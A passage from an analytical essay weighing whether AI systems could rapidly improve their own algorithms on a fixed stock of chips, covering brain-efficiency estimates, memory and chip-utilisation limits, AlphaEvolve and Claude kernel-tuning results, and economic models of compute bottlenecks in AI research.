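| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
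| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better basic learning methods | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 7,000, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the high ends gives about 9 × 10^13, or about 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 10.

The largest estimated reduction in computation comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. Under that rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, and a person takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, the brain gets about one two-millionth of the data it should. A smaller network trained on more data could then match the brain's performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

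But researchers fitted the Chinchilla rule to transformers, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains. One piece of data a second is also a strange measure of what a person sees and hears over a lifetime. Byrnes thinks the argument may contain some truth but doubts that it explains most of the difference between brains and AI. He notes that people stop improving at many skills long before they run out of time to practise, and that the brain may store far less than its number of synapses suggests.

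Some of the other items have a clearer basis. A human expert spends at most about eight hours a day on focused study, while a machine can learn around the clock. Transformers reuse one set of connections in many places, which brains can't do, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby signals. These are real handicaps, but how much computation an AI saves by avoiding them is still a guess.

In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a critic asked why better learning methods should yield 3- to 30-fold gains rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold ones. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about what gains were possible and how large each might be. He called this estimate "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the overall range should be much wider. He still thinks the list of gains is somewhat informative, since the interviews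 might have turned up no large improvements.

Multiplying the items may also overstate the total. The transformer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved much less computation together than their separate savings would suggest. Better teaching material and more study time could overlap in the same way. The evidence suggests that human learning is well short of the best possible, but it provides little basis for estimating the gap.

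### Memory and stored knowledge

A brain stores information in the same synapses that process it, while a chip has to fetch numbers from separate memory. Byrnes quotes an estimate by Jacob Cannell, an independent AI researcher, that graphics chips of 2022 could do about a thousand low-precision operations for every byte they fetched. A program that had to fetch one byte for each of 10^14 synaptic signals a second would need about a hundred RTX 4090 graphics cards. One card can do nearly enough arithmetic, but it reads only about 10^12 bytes a second.

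A data centre can reduce the number of parameter reads per copy by running many copies of the same model together, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. A single copy can't share reads, so it would have to rely on a program that doesn't read all its stored knowledge for every thought. Human memory seems to work like that: a person may fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing.

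How much memory the program needs depends on how much a person knows. Byrnes first guessed about 10 gigabytes, roughly what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a program that needed 100 would have to store most of its data elsewhere. Byrnes still stands by his original forecast.

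Experiments on language models make it possible to convert such figures into a model size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts the models could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. This required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns and so can be reproduced only by memorising them. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

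A model that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would need 40 billion parameters to hold ten gigabytes (8 × 10^10 bits). At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would need about 22 billion. If each parameter takes up one byte of memory, the 40-billion-parameter model would fill half of an H100's memory. A hundred gigabytes of knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter, would need 400 billion parameters and the memory of five H100s.

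These sizes assume that the brain uses its synapses very inefficiently. The 10-gigabyte figure works out to about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. If each of 10^14 synapses held 2 bits, as parameters do, the total would be 25 terabytes, more than 300 H100s could hold. Byrnes lists this possibility among the ways he could be badly wrong. Cannell thinks that training a human-level system would take about a thousand graphics chips, more because of memory than arithmetic. So even if one card could handle the arithmetic, the memory could require a small data centre rather than a gaming PC.

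Memory limits rule out the most extreme claims. Yudkowsky once said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. That chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work in a complicated world. The 286 would also be too slow to process video from a camera, because it ran at roughly 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second, and even 640-by-480 video at 30 frames a second has about 9 million pixels a second. Yudkowsky's weaker suggestion, that human ingenuity might eventually fit such a mind on a home computer from 1995, has a similar memory problem.

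A model can look facts up instead of keeping them all in its parameters. A terabyte disk holds ten times the higher estimate of a person's knowledge, and its contents take no computation until the model reads them. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP to read 10,000 tokens of reference text. A model with 40 billion parameters that already knows the answer could write 250 tokens with the same amount of computation.

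Looking things up works best for facts that a model rarely needs and can find. A doctor can look up the dose of an unusual drug, but must already know enough medicine to suspect the disease it treats. A small model with a large library would therefore still need substantial knowledge in its parameters, and no experiment has shown the minimum it would need.

### Facts that require data

Some knowledge requires new observations, no matter how much computation a system has. Suppose two possible states of the world fit everything the system has observed. It will reach the same conclusion in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. To tell them apart, it needs an observation that would come out differently in each.

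The counting argument for sorting applies here too. Each yes-or-no answer can at most halve the possibilities, so identifying one unknown person among 8 billion takes at least 33 answers if everyone is equally likely. Intelligence helps a system choose good questions. If one of a thousand blood samples carries an infection, a laboratory that tests them separately may need 999 tests. A laboratory that tests a mixture of half the remaining samples each time needs only ten. No strategy can guarantee finding the infected sample in nine tests, because nine results have only 512 possible combinations.

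Prior knowledge can reduce the number of observations a system needs. A chemist can dismiss many drug candidates without testing them because earlier researchers tested similar compounds. A superintelligence could probably get much more out of existing records than people have. But it could not work out a patient's unmeasured blood type from records that did not imply it.

Data is a separate limit from hardware, so more chips often do little to relax it. Faster chips help when a system can collect data by running programs, but some data comes only from waiting for something to happen in the world. For example, more chips would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

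## Getting more work out of existing chips

A developer can also get more from a chip by running the same calculations faster. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, separates this from better algorithms with a simple formula. Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, writes:

intelligence per dollar = intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar

Better training methods mostly raise the first factor. Programs that keep a chip busier raise the second, as do cheaper chips. Nobody knows how high the first factor can go, but the second is limited on an existing chip because no program can exceed the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

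### Why arithmetic units stand idle

A chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, a parameter starts in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. It then moves to a small memory on the processor and from there into the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. The results collect in another small memory nearby. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, a post on the programmer's blog cudaforfun, describes a kernel as a map of the route the numbers take. A good kernel fetches the next numbers while the tensor cores work on the current ones, so that the cores don't sit idle waiting for data.

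Fetching numbers also takes energy. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory outside the processor took at least 1,300 picojoules, while multiplying them took about 4. High-bandwidth memory uses less energy than the memory he considered, but fetching a number from it still takes much more energy than multiplying it.

Two figures are enough to tell whether memory or arithmetic limits a program. A GB300 can do about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its memory can deliver about 8 trillion bytes a second. The first divided by the second is 625, so a program has to do about 625 operations with each byte it fetches to keep the chip fully busy. The time it needs is at least

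the larger of (operations ÷ peak rate) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

Suppose the chip runs a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each. To generate one token, it has to read all 100 gigabytes, which takes 12.5 milliseconds, so it can generate at most 80 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy 0.3% of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

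Serving many users together helps a great deal, because they share each reading of the parameters. With about 313 users, the arithmetic would take as long as that reading. But the chip must also store and read the context of each conversation. If each context takes up a gigabyte, the 188 gigabytes left in the GB300's memory can hold only 188 conversations. Reading the parameters and all the contexts then takes 36 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on the parameters takes 7.5, so memory is still the limit and utilisation is about 21%. The chip produces about 5,200 tokens a second in total, 65 times as many as for one user.

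Chips are easier to keep busy during training because they process thousands of tokens at a time. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. At 8-bit precision, the chip moves at least 3n² bytes to read the two matrices and write the result. The ratio is 2n/3 operations per byte, which passes 625 when n reaches about 940. Large models use matrices several thousand numbers wide, so memory need not limit how fast the chip multiplies them. Memory does limit many of the smaller steps between multiplications, such as normalisation, which do only a few operations on each number.

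Links between chips impose a similar limit. obs-wiki (2026), an anonymous Chinese site, calculates the ratio of operations to bytes transferred for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model whose specialised sections sit on different chips. If h numbers represent a token, sending them to a section and returning the result takes 3h bytes. The section does 6hd operations on them, where d is a measure of its width. That is 2d operations per byte, or about 6,100 when d is 3,072. At that ratio, a GB300 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 810 gigabytes of traffic a second. Its links within a rack can carry about 900 in each direction, but its connection to other racks carries only about 100, so the chip could reach only about an eighth of its peak if all the traffic had to leave the rack.

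### Dettmers's case that chips have little left to give

Tim Dettmers, whose estimate of the brain's computation was a million times Carlsmith's, thinks limits like these rule out runaway progress. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people who forecast superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process. Useful computation has to bring distant information together and then transform it locally. Smaller transistors have made the local step very efficient, but he says the resources needed to move information grow with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way. Designers can add amplifiers along the wire to make the growth closer to linear, but these use energy.

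Dettmers gives the example of the cache, the fast memory on a processor. Caches come in several levels, all built with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their contents lie further from the arithmetic units. He says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that did 10^19 operations a second, 2,000 times the GB300's 8-bit rate, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

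He thinks the transformer already suits these constraints about as well as any design could. It alternates between processing each token separately and applying attention, which he considers the simplest ways to transform information locally and gather it from a distance. He gives no calculation to support the claim that the design is "close to physically optimal". Even if the transformer moves data as efficiently as possible, another design might learn more from each operation, which is how the transformer improved on the LSTM.

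Dettmers argues that graphics chips stopped improving in performance per unit cost around 2018, and that the gains since then have come from features that a manufacturer can add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in bulk, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. He still expects some gains from better memory and packaging, and from improvements to whole racks of chips, but thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

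Number precision is the easiest of these features to check. A parameter takes up two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 and half a byte at 4. In the earlier example, 4-bit parameters would let the GB300 read the model in 6.25 milliseconds instead of 12.5. Lower-precision numbers also need smaller arithmetic circuits. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so chips group the numbers into small blocks and store a scale for each block. The same 16 patterns can then represent tiny values in one block and large ones in another. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes how Blackwell's tensor cores handle these scales as part of the multiplication.

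Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer tested how far this can go by comparing models that took up the same total amount of memory, so that a model with less precise parameters could have more of them. Four bits per parameter usually gave the best results. At three, the extra parameters no longer made up for the rounding errors. Such experiments can't rule out better methods at lower precision, but the further gain would be small, since going from four bits to one would cut memory traffic by at most a factor of four. One-bit parameters also couldn't hold the 2 bits of knowledge per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so the model would need more of them. In August 2024, Dettmers left this line of research to work on coding agents, partly because he saw diminishing returns.

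Finally, Dettmers argues that in any field, equal steps of progress need exponentially growing resources, because new ideas usually refine old ones and so overlap with them. Cheaper chips used to offset this in AI. If each step needs ten times as much computation as the last, it costs the same when chips have become ten times cheaper in the meantime, but ten times as much when their price has stopped falling. Dettmers concluded that large-scale training had one or two years of growth left. A superintelligence would face the same costs, so he thinks it would fill gaps in what people can already do but never achieve runaway self-improvement.

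Dettmers's account of data movement is sound, and the example above shows how much it matters. His claim about chips is harder to accept. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says graphics chips have improved faster than Moore's law for AI work, and gives most of the credit to the tensor core. This doesn't quite contradict Dettmers, because he was writing about performance per unit cost and counts the tensor core as one of his single-use features. But six such features in a row look a lot like a trend. He has good reasons to think the gains from lowering precision are nearly exhausted, but they don't show that designers will fail to find a seventh feature of some other kind.

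Dettmers also suspected that AI progress was reaching a plateau, but the evidence so far is against him. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company's best model of early 2025 could complete software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. A year later the figure was 12 hours, and for Claude Mythos Preview it was at least 16. Those gains came from better training and larger budgets as well as from chips, so they don't show whether his claim about hardware is right.

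### How much room utilisation leaves

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also leads work on kernels at Together AI, a company that rents out AI chips and has a commercial interest in faster software for them. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his reply, says that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% chip utilisation, and that inference is often in single digits. Fu concludes that today's systems are far from the limits of existing chips.

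The 20% figure is roughly right for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, that averages about 326 teraFLOP per second per chip, which is 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 16% of its 8-bit peak. The 16% figure is fairer because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8 bits.

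A program at 20% of peak can become at most five times as fast if it does the same operations in the same number format, because

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

In practice, the possible gain is smaller. Hazy Research (2024) found that even simple test programs on the H100 reached about 63% of its peak unless they used instructions new to that chip. With those instructions, large matrix multiplications come closer to the peak, but a training run also includes slower steps and time spent waiting for other chips. Chips also reduce their clock speed when they reach their power limit. If a training run could go from 20% to 60% of peak, it would run three times as fast.

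Fu also sees room for improvement in training with 4-bit numbers. He and Dettmers agree more on this than their titles suggest, since Dettmers says 4-bit arithmetic is the last large gain available from lower precision, and Fu says developers have yet to use it fully in training. The GB300's 4-bit peak is about 15,000 teraFLOP per second, three times its 8-bit peak. In Nvidia's test with 12,288 of these chips, each sustained 1,060 teraFLOP per second. The same chips could in principle do about 14 times as much arithmetic if every operation ran in 4 bits at full speed, with no loss in the quality of the model. Together AI speaks of software unlocking "the next order of magnitude", which is close to this upper limit.

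Part of Fu's argument is about what developers can do with more hardware, so it doesn't apply to a system with a fixed stock of chips. He calls today's models lagging indicators because developers trained them on older hardware and have yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 new chips. This is a good reason to expect better models soon.

Inference may offer larger gains when memory bandwidth isn't the limit, since a program at 5% utilisation could in theory become 20 times as fast. With one user, however, the GB300 in the example above uses 0.3% of its arithmetic and all of its memory bandwidth, so a better kernel for the same calculation would not make it faster. The developer has to change the calculation so that it needs fewer bytes for each token.

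One way to get more work out of a chip is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model accepts three tokens on average, each reading of its parameters yields three tokens instead of one. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict, because the large model rejects more of the small model's drafts.

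Gains can be far larger when the software starts out poor. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers raised the output of AMD's MI355X chips on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days. Each chip started at about 20 tokens a second, which implies about 2,200 at the end. The programmers' 31 sets of changes included 4-bit parameters and kernels that combine several steps to avoid sending intermediate results to memory and back. The model was new and nobody had yet adapted the software to the MI355X, so the first version wasted nearly all of the chip's capacity.

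Dettmers accepts that small operators can still get more work out of their chips. He thinks better software could let them run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own models. He believes the largest companies already have most of that efficiency because they have enough users to keep their chips busy and engineers to tune them.

### What AI systems have sped up

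AI systems already do some of this tuning. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. An evaluator, which people usually supply, then scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to encryption on Google's AI chips, says that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

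The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication kernels, circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported these gains in 2025:

| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
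| Compiler-generated code for attention | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

The kernel result shows that a large speedup in one part of training can save little time overall. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast and total training time fell by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To speed up a whole training run several times over, an AI would have to improve nearly everything in it.

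A saving of 0.7% is worth a lot to Google, since it equals 7,000 machines out of every million. But it is small compared with the number of machines people buy each year.

The result on matrices improves on a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, and Strassen's takes 49 when a program applies it twice. A program can treat a larger matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and then divide each block in the same way. For matrices 16,384 numbers wide, seven such divisions would save

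1 − (48/49)^7 ≈ 13%

of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs. But methods of this kind add extra additions and extra movement of data, and tensor cores have circuits for the ordinary method. The discovery matters more to mathematics than to the speed of existing chips.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months learning which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method also depends on an automatic test of each candidate. Speed is easy to test because a computer can run a kernel, time it and check its output. According to John D. Cook's *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?*, however, most AI-driven work on kernels has tuned them for one or a few problem sizes. A general-purpose kernel has to be fast and correct for all of them.

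AI systems have improved quickly at this work. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said AI agents could now help write kernels, which he regards as one of the hardest programming jobs. He compared using them to managing interns, who need clear instructions and someone knowledgeable enough to judge their work.

To measure the improvement, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The estimate doesn't cover what an expert could achieve in a month.

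The cap of five applies only to code that already runs at 20% of peak, so Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up must have started from far less efficient code. If the final version did the same operations in the same format and reached 50% of peak, the original ran at about 1%. Some of the speed-up may also have come from removing unnecessary operations. Neither low utilization nor unnecessary work is unusual in simple code. In the GB300 example, serving 188 users together instead of one at a time, a method every large AI company already knows, raised output 65-fold.

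The same AI would therefore gain much less on a leading developer's main training code, where engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide there, though that system dates from early 2025, when Anthropic's models achieved a threefold speedup on the simple test. A more capable successor could probably save more. But if the training code started at 20% of the chips' peak speed, it could become at most five times faster without a change to the number format or the algorithm.

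## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes computation

The main objection to the idea that a superintelligence could find much better algorithms without more hardware is that testing new algorithms takes computation. Machine learning is empirical, and many ideas that look good on paper fail in practice. An AI system can test a faster kernel in seconds by running it, but to test a new training method it usually has to train models, which takes far more chip time. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could design far more experiments than they could run.

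They could waste less computation by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping the failures early, but after that the number of experiments would stop rising. If good ideas also became harder to find, each discovery would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research:

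Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α determines how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so eventually only the compute term is left. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, the limit is

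maximum speed = (1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|)

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour is realistic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

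Davidson treats α as less important than ρ and sets it to one half, but α strongly affects the maximum speed. If a company buys the most cost-effective mix of inputs, α equals compute's share of its research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds went on compute, α is two-thirds, and the maximum speed at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

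The AI researchers also need chips to run on. The maximum speed is proportional to K, so moving half of a developer's experiment chips to running AI researchers would halve that speed. Developers have already begun to shift compute this way. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

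### What factories can tell us about AI research

Researchers at Epoch AI used the formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute. They had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they borrowed one from manufacturing. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval had estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories was about 0.7, meaning that when wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machinery, factories use about 7% more machinery per worker. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a maximum speed of about six times today's. The researchers concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how they got that figure, but he agrees that ρ = −0.4 would prevent very fast progress. He reports that other economic estimates of ρ range from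 −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

One of his reasons to distrust these numbers is that the ratio of labour to capital in the underlying data often varies by only about a factor of two, while AI might multiply research labour by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The factory estimate therefore deserves little weight, but the true maximum could be higher or lower.

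Labour and capital also replace each other more easily in the long run. A factory that doubles its staff this year gains little if the workers have to share the same machines, but over decades its owners can redesign the process. Long-run economic growth fits a ρ of about 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. They could probably reorganise some of it that quickly, but factory owners adapt partly by buying different machines, which a system with a fixed stock of chips can't do.

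As an extreme case, he imagines unlimited AI researchers doing an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. He admits this isn't feasible. It also wouldn't save any hardware, because AI systems themselves run on chips. A model with 40 billion parameters does about 80 billion operations to write a single token, so doing a sum by reasoning would take vastly more computation than doing it directly on a chip.

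The factory data also show the effect of hiring more workers of the same kind, not of making workers cleverer. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times faster. With equal weights, the factory estimate caps the speedup at 5.7 even with unlimited labour, so the estimate and the median guess can't both be right. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but better researchers clearly can get more out of the same compute. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

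Better predictions of which experiments will succeed can speed up research only so much. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, a researcher who could always pick the successful ones in advance would make discoveries twenty times as fast with the same chips. To go faster still, the researcher would need ideas that each yield a larger improvement, or tests that use less computation.

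Davidson also objects that the formula makes research depend on its scarcest input, when a developer may need only one good way to improve AI. It could learn from small experiments, write software that helps an existing model use tools, or have models produce training data for their successors. These methods need different amounts of compute, and a developer would choose the one that needs the least, but they all need some. Generating training data already takes up part of the research compute that Denain and Wu counted, and developers have to run a model to test its tools.

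He also expects a higher limit because the low ones seem implausible to him. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as improving every part of the software and running smaller experiments. Their suggestions are sensible, but his estimate is a judgement about the quantity in dispute, and he accepts that a critic could simply believe in the low limit.

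He says that within his preferred range, compute bottlenecks make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That overstates the case a little. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would already be three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2, and with 100,000 times the labour it would be about sixteen times as fast.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines this as an increase in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, without more hardware. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, a 100,000-fold gain would normally take ten and a half years, so progress would have to average more than ten times its present speed. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, it would have to average more than five times its present speed. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold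 increase in labour would be roughly enough for either speedup, but only if ideas didn't become harder to find.

### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson also replies that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a developer has 10^27 FLOP for research, and each experiment uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model to a certain level of ability, so it can run a thousand experiments. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, each experiment uses 10^23 FLOP and it can run ten thousand. The number of experiments therefore grows along with research labour, whereas the objection assumed it was fixed.

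A critic can answer that old levels of ability don't matter much. Researchers want to know what will improve the next leading model, so they may need to test ideas at close to its scale. If the leading model takes 10^26 FLOP and a useful experiment takes 1% of that, a developer with enough computation for a thousand experiments can still run only a thousand after its algorithms improve, though each one will be more informative about powerful models.

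Davidson replies that this argument would also have predicted a slowdown in the past. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is evidence that researchers don't need a constant supply of such experiments, but it is weakened by the fact that companies hired many more researchers over the same period. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured improvement may also have come from better data and a few scale-dependent inventions. Those gains could have continued while new discoveries slowed.

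### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the size of that response with the equation

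ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, so compute per employee rises sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. With any elasticity above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that progress has no maximum speed.

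Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They defined this number as

E = x × (research compute ÷ compute of frontier training)

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

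The same spending record leads to opposite results because, relative to wages, operations became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought so many more operations that compute took a larger share of their spending, as it would if compute were a good replacement for staff. Experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so fast, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on them, as they would if they couldn't do without experiments.

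The data are poor, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Their headcounts include office and product staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent closer to nine times as much on research compute as on training compute that year. That difference alone wouldn't matter, because multiplying research compute by a constant changes only the constant in the equation.

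The assumption that the ratio never changed is a more serious problem. It means that, in the data, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, apart from the factor x. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on how headcounts moved with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

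The more optimistic result isn't secure either. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1. Taken literally, it implies a maximum speed of about 325 times today's with equal weights, though its margin of error includes 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The estimates for near-frontier experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

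Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The version based on operations has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data would rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

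On a fixed stock of chips, the largest possible training run would stop growing too. Near-frontier experiments would then stop requiring more and more computation, unlike in the period Whitfill and Wu studied. But the number of these experiments would also be fixed, because a better algorithm reduces the computation needed for the frontier run and for a test at a given fraction of its scale by the same proportion. AI researchers could get around this limit by increasing x. If a run at a ten-thousandth of full scale could teach them what now takes a run at a hundredth, they could run 100 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treated x as constant, so their estimates don't show how far a superintelligence could raise it.

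### What researchers have found with few chips

Small experiments can produce useful ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the programmer Keller Jordan began in 2024, people compete to train a small language model in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and has to reach a fixed loss on a collection of web text. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 contestants had reduced this to about three. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-minute run costs 80 cents. The starting recipe took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, so the compute for one training run of 10^26 FLOP would be enough for about 13 million runs of that recipe.

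Cunningham and colleagues cover a longer period for a similar target. They say better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress on such a small model can therefore be rapid, although training time also depends on how fully a program uses its chips. Tuning a recipe for one model, dataset and machine may also produce tricks that work nowhere else.

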